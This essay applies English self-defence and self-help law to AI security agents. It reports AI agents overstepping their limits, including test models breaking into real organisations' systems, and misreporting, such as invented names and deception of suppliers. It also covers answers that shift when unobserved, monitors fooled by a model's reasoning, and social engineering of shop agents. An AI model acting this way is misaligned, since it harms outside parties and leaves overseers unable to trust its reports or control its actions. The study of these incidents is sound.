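In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It found wholesalers on the web, ordered stock by email (another model wrote the replies), set prices, and told a second agent when to fill the machine. It could keep notes, but it could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

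Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, with a mean final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent ordered goods and treated them as delivered when they had not arrived, so its instructions to fill the machine produced errors. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives, and announced that the business had closed.

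The simulation kept charging the fee. The agent treated the next $2 as theft and addressed a report to the FBI about an "automated cyber financial crime". When the test's automatic messages prompted it to continue, the agent replied that this was now solely a matter for law enforcement. It later put the amount stolen at $24.

The agent's mistake was in seeing a threat, not in how it responded, since a report to the police is about the mildest protective action there is. If the business really had closed, an unexplained charge might well have been theft, so a test of honest belief would have excused the agent even for an action that needed an excuse. A test of reasonable belief would not have, because the same fee had been charged every day from the start and the agent had no good reason to think that an email could stop it.

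A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, accused a simulated supplier of taking its money and sending nothing. He had sent the goods, but the agent had checked its stock only once, before they arrived. It emailed him every day and cut its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second. One email demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The agent could only write to him, but if it had controlled his account, the same belief could have led it to do him much more harm.

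Most of the breakdowns began when an agent read the expected delivery date in an email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person would have waited or checked again. The trouble was not a shortage of memory, since several models stopped selling goods weeks after their memory had filled up, and one did worse when the researchers gave it more.

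### What later models get wrong

Those models are old now. The current version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and scores agents on their final bank balance. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of about $15,500. An agent that earns this much is unlikely to have had a long breakdown like those seen in 2025, so such breakdowns seem to be much less of a problem for the best models.

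Andon Labs' more recent complaints are about dishonesty. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), also by Andon Labs, argues that models will behave badly if their training rewards it, but will justify the behaviour to themselves.

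One such justification is that nobody real is involved. Petersson (2026), in the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, said Claude Fable considered refusing a customer a refund for a faulty product on the ground that a simulated person could not be harmed. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Andon Labs found that a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, recalled the paper about the test. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and that customers' complaints were test questions. It was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds, but it traded timidly and finished twelfth.

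The 2025 agents wrongly concluded that crimes had happened. The newer mistake is to take a real situation for a test. It would be just as dangerous in a warehouse, because an agent that thought the contractor was fictional would have no reason to avoid injuring his foot.

### Suspected theft in a real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a real shop from a fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that when a member of staff claimed to have seen several people taking things without paying, Claudius asked which items had gone so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody had identified them. It then tried to hire that member of staff as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It dropped the idea when a colleague pointed out that it had no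 authority to employ anyone.

Claudius had only one person's word for the accusation, though it may well have been true. Its first question was what the thieves had taken, which assumed that there had been a theft. Its plans were harmless mainly because it could not carry them out.

An agent in another real deployment reacted worse, although nobody had alleged a theft. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an incident in which staff had not responded for about half an hour while customers were asking for refunds. The agent acting as chief executive wrote many pages about a "nuclear" payment apocalypse and created many useless tasks. Andon Labs found that such language tends to build up as models exchange messages with themselves and one another, and warned that it could lead to catastrophic misunderstandings.

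### Four break-ins during security tests

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations over seven runs of cybersecurity exercises. Their task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's machine. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left them connected.

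These models were in a similar situation to the wholesaler's agent, although none of them was protecting anything. People had given them wrong information, and they then saw evidence that should have made them doubt it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, gave a first account of three of the cases. Anthropic thought at the time that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Its longer assessment in September found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic also said there that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

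Claude Mythos 5 worried the investigators most. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes between actions, it repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. At one point it wrote that a website's defences looked like the real internet. In the next step it wrote that going ahead on the real internet would be wrong, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation after all.

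An unreleased research model put more effort into checking. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This was lucky, because when the researchers reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 knew the company was real, but wrongly assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. The wholesaler's agent makes a similar mistake about the auditor, whose account really is copying customer records but has permission to do so. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable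 to abandon its task.

Having no way to quit may have affected the models' conclusions. The researchers reran the unreleased model from shortly after it lost its original target, this time telling it that it could end the exercise without penalty if something in the environment had failed. It gave up within four turns every time. Without that option, it had an incentive to conclude that whatever it could reach was a legitimate target. An agent judged only by the number of thieves it stops has a similar incentive to classify others as thieves.

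Corrections also wore off quickly. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but in 40% if three turns of its own activity came in between. If the wholesaler tells the agent at closing time to expect a contractor, the message might lose much of its effect by 2 a.m.

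### What would show that a model believed something?

The honest-belief test requires only that the defender really held the belief, but it is not obvious what holding a belief means for software. If an alarm only sorts people into staff and intruders, its log entry is the closest thing it has to a belief, and an investigator can read it. A language model is a harder case because it also produces text about what it believes, and that text may not match what it does.

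An agent's written reasoning sometimes reveals a lie. When a customer asked one of Andon Labs' shop agents for the names of its pricing team, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had no real names to give, then supplied four invented ones. But Andon Labs warns that deception can be hard to tell from forgetfulness. Written reasoning is also much weaker evidence that a model was sincere than that it lied.

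Anthropic tested this by pausing the record of Mythos 5's run at many points and asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it first committed to its most harmful plan, it said they might in as many as 88% of its answers. Some 200 actions later, this had fallen to about 15%, although the model had been gathering more evidence that the internet was real. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27% against 13%) when the question said that its operators would not see the answer. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to between 1 and 2% when asked why it was going ahead despite that chance.

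A better test is whether the belief explains the behaviour. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the target was simulated, signs that the target was real should have stopped it. At one stage, when such signs were added, the model said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet ended that line of attack, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. Similarly, a jury would be unlikely to accept that a householder lowered the shutter on a man because he took him for a burglar if it learned that he would have done the same to almost anybody.

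Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, mainly with natural language autoencoders, which turn that activity into short written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the description contained a signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Its researchers still put most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because they have the most experience interpreting them. They found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

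After weeks of work, with access that no court is likely to have, the developer could not say for certain whether the model held the belief it had stated hundreds of times. This weakens the suggestion that good logs would make honest belief easier to judge in software than in people. If courts applied the criminal burden of proof to an agent's belief, this kind of doubt would count in the operator's favour.

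Reasonable belief is easier to investigate, because investigators can show the same information to a fresh copy of the model, which is impossible with a human defendant. Anthropic did this with each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received. The fresh copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems, but Mythos 5 had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the incident.

The comparison is a little unfair because the fresh copies saw each item alone, whereas Mythos 5 had first read an instruction saying that it had no internet access. That instruction was a decent reason to expect a simulation. By the standard that the Supreme Court applied to police briefings, Mythos 5's belief may have been reasonable at first, but it soon became unreasonable.

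### When a 99% accurate detector is usually wrong

Besides bias, an agent may see threats where there are none because real threats are rare. Suppose a security company runs the wholesaler's agent at many sites, and together the agents check 1,000,000 events, such as a door opening or an account copying files. Only 100 are real threats. The detector catches 99% of those and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless events. These figures are invented, but a detector with these rates would seem quite accurate.

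The detector catches 99 of the 100 threats. It also raises 9,999 false alarms by flagging 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are right.

| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | About 100 | About 50% |

In the first row, an agent that locked the doors at every alarm would lock in about a hundred innocent people for each thief. If the false alarm rate were cut to a hundredth, about half the alarms would be real. That is ample reason to wake the owner, but bringing down a shutter on somebody would be hard to defend.

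A householder rarely finds a stranger in his kitchen at 3 a.m., and a large share of the strangers he does find are intruders. An AI agent examines every delivery, cleaner and late shift, so nearly everyone it looks at is innocent. Whether its belief that someone is a threat is reasonable therefore depends on how often its alarms are right, which cannot be worked out from the detector's accuracy alone, even if that is 99%.

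A second check would help if it made different mistakes from the first. With the 1% detector, an independent check of the same quality would leave about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones. But a second copy of the same model is not independent. In Project Vend, a supervising agent approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that the supervisor shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. An agent could get new information by checking the maintenance calendar or asking the man his name.

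Someone also has to follow up the alarms to find out how many were false, and an agent may be a poor judge of its own record. Petersson described a café whose AI manager defended its opening hours because there were no sales outside them, although the café had never been open at any other time. Similarly, an agent that locked out every stranger for a year could take the absence of thefts by strangers as evidence that the locks were working, even if none of those strangers had meant to steal.

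### The same mistake in a thousand warehouses

Suppose 1,000 warehouses each employ a human guard, and each guard has a 1% chance of mistaking a visiting contractor for a burglar. About ten guards will make that mistake, probably for different reasons. If the warehouses all used copies of one AI agent instead, the average number of mistakes might be the same, but they would tend to happen at the same time. The agents would make no mistakes on most nights, but if the contractor's firm issued a new jacket that the camera software misread, every warehouse he visited would lock him in.

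The documented failures recur across runs and across models. In the incident involving Opus 4.7, the model attacked the same real company in all four separate runs. In Vending-Bench, models from different developers made the same assumption about delivery dates, so even buying agents from several suppliers might not spread the risk as much as an operator would hope.

Excusing an honest mistake has wider consequences when an AI agent makes it than when a person does. If a court excuses one frightened householder, its decision has little bearing on the next, who will have his own reasons and may never meet an intruder. If it excuses an agent because its belief was honest, it excuses the same mistake at every site, because each copy holds the belief just as honestly. But the first injury alerts the operator to the problem. If the operator leaves the software running unchanged, a court applying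 a test of reasonableness can take that into account the second time.

### Beliefs that outsiders plant

An agent can also misread a threat because someone has deceived it. Agents act on emails, chat messages and documents, which strangers can write. In prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions into text that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. An outsider can also deceive an agent without giving it instructions, by telling it something false.

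In one of Andon Labs' shops, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only a user's name, so it had little chance of telling the two profiles apart. No sale went through, because a human still had to approve the purchase. At Anthropic, an employee convinced the agent Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for its new chief executive.

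Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried harder to deceive the agent running their shop. The shop had no sensors or door locks, according to a reporter's account in To Vima, so the agent depended on what people told it. Particle.news' *Anthropic’s AI Vending Test Exposes Real-World Weaknesses to Social Engineering* reports that forged PDFs and fake board minutes convinced the agent to stop trying to make a profit.

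At the warehouse, a thief could email the agent and claim to be the contractor. Someone with a grudge could do more harm by warning the agent that a burglar in a contractor's jacket was on his way. The real contractor would then arrive on time and match the description, so the agent might mistake him for the burglar.

Making the agent more suspicious only partly solves this problem. When Andon Labs replaced the model running its café, Petersson found the new one much harder to manipulate, but it also turned down an offer of publicity that he thought might have been worth taking. A very suspicious agent might reject the forged warning but also refuse to believe the contractor when he gave his name.

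Under section 76(5) of the 2008 Act, a defender cannot rely on a mistaken belief "attributable to intoxication that was voluntarily induced". If a drunk man sincerely mistakes his neighbour for a burglar, the court will not judge his force as if the neighbour had been one, because his earlier choice to drink led to the mistake.

From the agent's side, a false belief planted by someone else is more like the effect of a spiked drink than of voluntary drinking. Section 76(5) stops a defender from relying on a mistake caused by voluntary intoxication, but it does not apply when somebody else caused the intoxication without the defender's consent. Nor does it apply to a sober person who believed a lie, so he can still rely on his honest mistake.

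The operator's position is closer to the drinker's because it chose to connect the agent to an inbox that anyone can write to and to give the same agent control of a shutter. The analogy is imperfect, since a business needs to read its email and a guard doesn't need to drink. But it suggests a workable rule that an operator could not rely on its agent's mistaken belief if the belief came from a source that the operator knew strangers could tamper with and did nothing to check.

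A test of reasonable belief would already cover clumsy forgeries, because a careful agent would doubt them. The extra rule would matter for convincing ones. In the MacBook case, the agent could hardly have known that it was talking to an impostor, so its belief about who was asking may have been reasonable, even though the price was foolish. The people who built the messaging link could have prevented the mistake by showing the agent more than a name.

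## The householder and the burglar

Suppose the agent is right that the man in the loading bay is a burglar. It still has to decide how much force it may use against him. In England, public argument about using force against burglars has centred on Tony Martin, a Norfolk farmer who shot two burglars in 1999.

### Tony Martin

Martin lived alone in a dilapidated farmhouse called Bleak House. Thieves had broken into the farm several times, and he had a low opinion of the police response. On the night of 20 August 1999, Brendan Fearon, about 30, and Freddie Barras, 16, broke a ground-floor window and climbed in. Martin fired an unlicensed pump-action shotgun at least three times without warning. He hit Fearon in both legs and Barras in the legs and back. Barras died a short distance from the house.

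Martin told the jury that he was halfway down the stairs when a torch blinded him, and that he fired because he feared for his life. The prosecution argued that he had been lying in wait. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Martin v R* (2001) describes forensic evidence that did not fit his account. Three spent cartridges lay in the room where the burglars had been, and at least two shots could not have come from the stairs. Neighbours had also heard him say that the best way to stop burglars was to shoot them. The jury convicted him of murder, by a majority of ten to two, and of wounding Fearon with intent.

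On appeal, new lawyers produced a psychiatrist who thought Martin had a paranoid personality disorder and would have seen far more danger than an average person. They argued that this evidence might have affected the jury's view of whether it was reasonable to fire. Lord Woolf, the Lord Chief Justice, held that a jury deciding whether a defender used too much force may consider his physical characteristics, but should not consider a psychiatric condition except in unusual cases. Self-defence therefore failed. The court did accept the evidence as support for diminished responsibility, a partial defence to murder, so it replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter and the life sentence with five years. The Law Gazette reports a later ruling that a defendant's insanity could not be used to set the standard of reasonable force.

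A bias in an agent's training or settings is the closest equivalent to Martin's disorder. A developer might, for example, tune the agent to treat any loss of stock as a disaster. On the reasoning in *Martin*, that bias would explain why the agent brought the shutter down on a burglar, but it would not make the force reasonable. The instructions an operator writes in advance are comparable to Martin's remarks to his neighbours at a Farm Watch meeting, though an instruction to injure burglars would be a clearer statement of intent than anything he said there.

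### What Parliament changed in 2013

Many people thought the jury had got it wrong. In a *Sun* poll cited in *Use of Force in Protecting Property* (Getzler, 2006), only 4% agreed with the conviction. Several Conservative MPs then tried to change the law. A bill Patrick Mercer introduced in the 2004–05 session would have let owners use anything short of grossly disproportionate force to protect property as well as people, possibly on commercial premises too (Hickling, *The Abandonment of Proportionality*). The wholesaler might have benefited from the bill, but it failed, and the exception Parliament enacted in 2013 is much narrower.

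Under section 76(5A) of the 2008 Act, a householder's force cannot count as reasonable if it was grossly disproportionate. For everyone else, force need only be disproportionate to defeat the defence. It does not follow that householders may do anything that is not grossly disproportionate, although Hickling read the provision that way and Stannard, in *The Englishman's Castle*, notes that the Home Secretary of the day had described its aim in similar terms.

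The case of Denby Collins showed that this reading was wrong. At about 3 a.m. on 15 December 2013, Collins walked through the unlocked front door of a family home. The householder, a 51-year-old builder known in court as B, had fallen asleep in front of the television. He forced Collins to the floor in a headlock and held him there for about six minutes while his wife called the police. Collins had her car keys in his hand. When officers arrived, his face was purple and he was not breathing. Paramedics revived him, but nobody expected him to recover from his serious injuries.

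Prosecutors decided not to charge B, and the prosecutor who reviewed the case assumed that a householder could lawfully use disproportionate force unless it was grossly disproportionate. Collins's family argued that such a law would fail to protect the right to life. In the High Court's *Collins, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* (2016), Sir Brian Leveson rejected the claim because the prosecutor had misread the law. If a householder honestly believed he needed to use force, the jury must first ask whether the force was grossly disproportionate on the facts as he believed them to be. If it was, the defence fails. If it was not, the jury must still ask whether it was reasonable.

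Leveson thought force that was "completely over the top" would normally fail at the first question. His example of disproportionate force that might pass the second was that of a householder who could have retreated but chose to fight. A jury might think that choice made his force disproportionate, yet find it reasonable because he was in his own home. If a jury found that a man had used disproportionate force in the street, his defence would fail.

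Steven Ray challenged this interpretation in 2017. According to 6KBW's *Weekly Digest 2 October 2017* (2017), he had stabbed his partner's former boyfriend to death during a fight at her home. He said he thought the man had a weapon or might reach for a nearby knife. The trial judge followed *Collins*, and the jury convicted Ray of murder. His lawyers argued on appeal that this approach left householders no better off than anyone else.

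Five judges dismissed the appeal and held that the 2013 Act had only "slightly refined the common law" (quoted in Card and Molloy, *Card, Cross & Jones Criminal Law*, 2018). The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) concluded that "very little has changed".

| Force, on the facts as the defender believed them | Ordinary case | Householder case |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | Almost always reasonable | Almost always reasonable |
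| Disproportionate, but not grossly | Unreasonable | The jury decides |
| Grossly disproportionate | Unreasonable | Unreasonable |

### Who counts as a householder?

Section 76(8A) sets four conditions, and a defender has to meet all of them.

The special rule for householders applies only when the householder relies on common law self-defence, which includes defending another person. A man who hits a burglar only to save his television is defending property, so the ordinary rule applies to him even in his own home. The ordinary rule also applies if he relies only on the separate defence of preventing crime.

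The defender must be in a dwelling, or partly in one, when he uses the force. Armed forces accommodation counts, and a vehicle or boat that someone lives in can count too. The householder exception also covers a workplace that connects internally with the defender's home, such as a shop with a flat above it. Hickling finds that extension hard to reconcile with a law meant for startled householders. The extension could cover a loading bay if a caretaker lived in a flat that opened onto it and was afraid for his own safety.

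The defender must not be a trespasser himself, but he need not be law-abiding in other respects. Johnston (2024) explains this in *Defence of Property and Reasonable Force*, in a note on *R v Gill*. Police broke down a drug dealer's door at 6 a.m., and he stabbed the first officer in the arm. He said he had feared that the people coming in were connected with his criminal activity. The trial judge thought Parliament could not have meant to help such a man. The Court of Appeal held that he could use the exception if he had believed that the officer was a trespasser.

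The remaining condition is that the householder believed the other person was a trespasser, and an honest mistake is enough. The householder exception did not apply to Emma-Jayne Magson, who killed her partner, because she had not believed he was a trespasser. 36 Group's *Court of Appeal decision on householder defence* notes that he had a key.

The wholesaler's agent may well believe that the contractor is a trespasser, and it is in the building with the owner's permission, but the householder exception does not cover it because it is protecting stock rather than people and the warehouse is nobody's home. The exception fits an agent guarding a customer account even less, since an account is not a place. Even an agent in a private house might not qualify, because the defender has to be in the building, and it is doubtful whether software that controls the locks from a distant server is. An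 operator that wants to copy English law should therefore use the ordinary rule, under which any disproportionate force is unreasonable.

The reasons for the exception do not fit a warehouse either. Stannard draws on research into people's attachment to their homes, which give them privacy and a sense of control. A burglary can do lasting damage to that feeling, even if insurance covers the stolen goods. A wholesaler may be angry about stolen stock, but he is unlikely to feel that the thief has invaded part of himself.

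### What has to be in proportion to what?

Proportion is a separate requirement from necessity. Force is necessary if nothing milder would work. If that were the only limit, Hickling points out, people could kill in response to the most trivial interference. Suppose the man in the bay is walking away with a £60 drill, and the agent can stop him only by dropping the shutter on his legs. The force would be necessary to save the drill, but wildly disproportionate to its loss.

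A jury compares the harm that the defender believed he was preventing with the degree of force he used. Section 76 defines the degree of force as its type and amount, and does not mention the resulting injury. A moderate push therefore presumably does not become disproportionate just because the burglar trips and breaks his wrist. An agent's designer should still consider foreseeable injuries, because the type of force largely determines which injuries are likely. For example, a heavy shutter can crush a foot even when it works as intended.

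A threat to property alone can hardly ever justify serious injury, although there is no fixed scale for weighing stock against pain. Stannard thinks killing someone to protect property must be disproportionate, since even the householder's privacy and dignity are worth far less than a life. Hickling relies on the legal scholar Fiona Leverick, who argues that an attacker loses his right to life only while he poses an immediate and unjust threat to someone else's life. A thief who threatens only goods keeps that right. The argument is about killing, but much of it also applies to a crushed foot, because the foot may never heal properly, whereas a business can replace its stock.

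Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights indirectly supports the same ranking. It lists the purposes for which force may cause death without breaching the right to life. These include defending a person from unlawful violence but not protecting property. The support is indirect because Leveson held in *Collins* that this list was not the test for the law governing private householders.

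Other legal systems have ranked these interests differently. Stannard describes Indiana's code as allowing even deadly force where reasonably necessary to stop an unlawful entry. In England, the court in *Hussey* (1924) approved deadly force against a trespasser trying to throw a family out of its house, though Stannard doubts that the case is still good law.

Getzler traces this disagreement to two ways of thinking about ownership. On the first, which he takes from the property theorist Jim Harris, the things people own are entirely separate from the people themselves, so stealing a man's goods is not an attack on his body. Getzler accepts that an owner may push away a purse-snatcher or shove a door shut on a housebreaker, but argues that only a threat to a person justifies severe force. On the second view, the law sometimes treats owners and their property as if they were one, so violence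 in defence of the property can seem justified even when nobody is in danger.

Burglary at night is hard to classify because it threatens both people and property. Roman law allowed people to kill a thief who came at night, but usually not one who came by day. One ancient explanation that Getzler discusses is that a night-time intruder expects to find people at home, who will be sleepy and surprised. The reasoning is reversed at a warehouse, where a burglar probably comes at 2 a.m. because he expects to meet nobody.

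A small wholesaler might object that another burglary would ruin him, harming him personally as well as his business. This is a fair argument for taking firmer measures to stop the theft of a lorryload of goods than the theft of one drill, but it doesn't justify serious injury. Martin had also suffered repeated thefts and felt that the police had let him down, but Lord Woolf said that police failings could not justify taking the law into his own hands.

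For an agent, the comparison also has to allow for doubt. A jury treats the threat the defender believed in as if it were real, but an agent may have only an estimate. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that a man is stealing £5,000 of stock. The expected loss is £3,000, and there is a 40% chance that the agent would be locking in or hurting an innocent man. Protecting £5,000 of stock would not justify serious injury even if the theft were certain, but the doubt also weakens the case for milder measures such as detention.

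### Does an agent need an allowance for imprecision?

The allowance in section 76(7) for a defender who cannot "weigh to a nicety" how much force he needs comes from *Palmer v R* (1971), in which Lord Morris had in mind someone acting "in a moment of unexpected anguish". Stannard explains that the allowance used to matter more because it helped defenders who had misjudged the danger, whom the rule on honest belief now largely covers. It still gives some latitude to people who used too much force even on the facts they believed, which Stannard sees as an excuse based on emotional pressure. It does not protect a defender whose force any reasonable jury would call excessive.

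That excuse is little help to an agent that feels no fear. The rule that an instinctive reaction is strong evidence of reasonable force does not transfer well to such an agent either. Jurors can learn something from a frightened man's reaction because they have similar instincts and can imagine being in his position. An agent's first response mostly reflects how its developer trained it, so it would be good evidence of what the situation required only if tests had shown that the agent usually chose well in similar situations.

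However, the first part of section 76(7) concerns the difficulty of measuring force exactly, not fear, and an agent can have that difficulty too. It may have two seconds before a man reaches the road, and only one blurred camera to watch him with. Faster computation will not give it another view of him. More thinking may not help either, as Claude Mythos 5 showed when it repeatedly explained away signs that its targets were real.

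This is a good argument for allowing some error in the amount of force, but a poor one for allowing error in the type. A door designed to close gently may press harder than anyone intended if the man suddenly turns into it, so a small margin of error seems fair. But the operator can choose between a siren and a steel shutter weeks in advance, after measuring how hard the shutter closes. An agent with poor information can also usually wait, because the wholesaler would lose some stock, whereas a householder under attack might die.

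English judges already distinguish between professionals and startled amateurs. Collins's lawyer compared B with two bouncers, one of whom had held a man in a headlock for eight minutes before the man died. Leveson replied that what is reasonable for a bouncer, whose job is to restrain people, is not necessarily the same for a householder who lacks that expertise. An agent installed to guard a warehouse is more like the bouncer, and its operator has less excuse than a householder for not having worked out the risks.

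### Four ways to deal with the man in the bay

The mildest option is an alarm, such as a siren or a recorded voice. It uses no force on anyone, so fairly frequent false alarms are acceptable. A thief will probably run, perhaps with whatever he is already carrying. A contractor can give his name, and the agent may learn more from that than from another minute of video.

Locking him out is nearly as mild. If the agent locks the inner door between the bay and the storeroom before he reaches it, he can still leave and the stock is safe. The contractor loses some working time. The agent should not close the door on him, and the operator should make sure beforehand that nobody will need the door as a fire exit.

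Locking him in uses the same kind of mechanism but takes away his liberty. The legal basis is also uncertain. Card and Molloy describe a 2017 case in which judges suggested, without having to decide the point, that the statutory defence of preventing crime requires a direct application of force and would not cover protesters who blocked an entrance by chaining themselves to the gates. Turning a lock by remote control might fall outside it too. In *Oraki v DPP* (2018), however, the Divisional Court held that common law self-defence and defence of another are not limited to cases involving force, and *Faraj* applied the common law defence of property to a detention. Together, these decisions make the common law the safer basis for the operator.

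Detention also has to protect something. If the storeroom is locked and the man's hands are empty, keeping him in the bay protects no stock and looks more like an arrest, which has stricter rules. Stannard describes the Canadian case of David Chen, a Toronto shopkeeper who had video of a man stealing flowers. When the man came back an hour later, Chen and two employees locked him in a van until the police arrived. Chen was right about the theft but still faced charges that included kidnapping and forcible confinement, because Canadian law allowed an arrest only during the crime or immediately afterwards. The court acquitted him on the basis that the thief had returned to steal more.

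The longer a detention lasts, the harder it becomes to justify. In *Collins*, nobody voiced concern for the man in the headlock until about two minutes before the police arrived. A locked bay is much less dangerous than a headlock, but an agent might not notice that the man inside was having an asthma attack. An operator that allows detention at all should limit it to a few minutes, have a person speak to the man throughout, and tell the agent to open the doors if nobody is available or he seems unwell.

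Physical force is the hardest option to justify, though the law does not forbid it. *Houseguests, trespassers and the use of reasonable force in ejectment* discusses an appeal by a houseguest convicted of assault for pushing someone. The Court of Appeal held that anyone lawfully occupying a property may use reasonable force to remove a trespasser. A human guard could probably take the man by the elbow and walk him to the door. A machine would have to be about as gentle, which rules out the shutter. An operator should not let its agent try this unless the machine has passed tests for it.

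If the man attacked a night cleaner, the agent would be protecting a person, and bringing the shutter down between the two might be proportionate even if it knocked the man over. The warehouse would still not be a dwelling, but the operator would not need the householder exception, because the ordinary rule already allows serious force against a serious attack.

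## R v Burns: when a peaceful remedy was available

A guard who takes a visitor gently by the elbow may still be acting unlawfully if he could easily have avoided using force. The leading example is R v Burns. In the early hours of 13 July 2008, Paul Burns drove to the red light area of Huddersfield and paid a sex worker £50. He took her to a more secluded place about ten minutes away, on the understanding that he would drive her back afterwards. By his own account, he then turned on the light inside the car, found her less attractive than he had thought, and asked her to get out. She refused. He pulled her out by the armpits, pushed her away when she tried to get back in, and drove off. The struggle left her with bleeding scratches and grazes on her legs.

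The trial judge told the jury that this force was unlawful even if Burns's account was true, and the jury convicted him of assault occasioning actual bodily harm. His lawyer argued on appeal that a car is like a house. A householder can withdraw a guest's permission to stay, for any reason or none, and use reasonable force if the guest refuses to leave.

The Court of Appeal doubted the comparison and dismissed the appeal in 2010. Lord Judge, the Lord Chief Justice, pointed out that Burns had not been defending himself or anyone else, preventing a crime, or protecting his car from damage. He had wanted the car to himself again. If any legal heading covered this, it was self-help, which the common law has always been reluctant to extend to situations that may end in violence.

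Lord Judge quoted two earlier cases. In *Southwark v Williams* (1971), which concerned homeless people squatting in empty council houses, Lord Justice Edmund Davies said that the law regards self-help "with the deepest suspicion" because necessity can easily become "a mask for anarchy". In *Lloyd v DPP* (1992), Lord Justice Nolan said that self-help involving force "can only be contemplated where there is no reasonable alternative".

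Burns lost for two reasons. The woman was in the car at his invitation, and they had agreed that he would drive her back, so changing his mind did not entitle him to throw her out. He could also have got his car back without force by driving her to where he had picked her up, and he admitted at the trial that nothing had stopped him from doing so. The judges accepted that an owner might be entitled to remove someone who had got into his car without permission, but only "in the last resort and when all reasonably practicable alternatives have failed".

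This reasoning applies to a visitor who overstays at the warehouse. If the contractor finishes his repair at 1 a.m. and sits in the loading bay eating a sandwich, he threatens nothing. The wholesaler may want its bay back, but the agent can ask him to leave, ring his firm or wake the owner. Using a closing door to push him out would be much like what Burns did.

The rule does not automatically apply when an agent stops a man walking off with a drill. The agent is protecting property from a crime, which Lord Judge said Burns was not doing. The court in *Burns* did not have to decide whether an unused peaceful alternative would also defeat the defence of protecting property from crime.

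### The clamped car and the garden wall

*Lloyd v Director of Public Prosecutions* shows how strict the self-help rule can be. According to the summary on the case-law site swarb.co.uk, Mr Lloyd left his car in a private car park where five large notices warned that a firm would clamp unauthorised vehicles. The firm clamped his car and asked for £25 to release it. He refused to pay, came back later and cut the two padlocks. He argued that the clamp was a trespass to his car and that this gave him a lawful excuse for the damage. The judges upheld his conviction because at worst he had suffered a civil wrong, which he could have taken to the civil courts.

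Six years later, the High Court reached a seemingly opposite result in *Chamberlain v Lindon*. Lindon had demolished a wall belonging to his neighbour, Chamberlain, to protect his right of way, and Chamberlain brought a private prosecution for criminal damage. The magistrates acquitted Lindon. The High Court upheld the acquittal under section 5 of the Criminal Damage Act 1971 because Lindon honestly believed that his means were reasonable, and said that he had no obligation to try the civil courts first. His nine-month delay did not defeat his defence because the wall was still blocking his way when he knocked it down.

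Both men had damaged property to end what they saw as a trespass or an obstruction, so the decisions are hard to reconcile. Part of the explanation may be that there are two kinds of lawful excuse. In *Unsworth v DPP*, as vLex reports it, Lord Justice Munby said that a defendant may show that the civil law entitled him to do the damage, or rely on the wider excuse in section 5. Lloyd's argument about trespass sounds like an appeal to the civil law, under which it matters whether he had an alternative. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the summary lists section 5 among the provisions in his case. After *Chamberlain*, a motorist who sincerely thought it reasonable to cut off a clamp seems to have at least an arguable defence.

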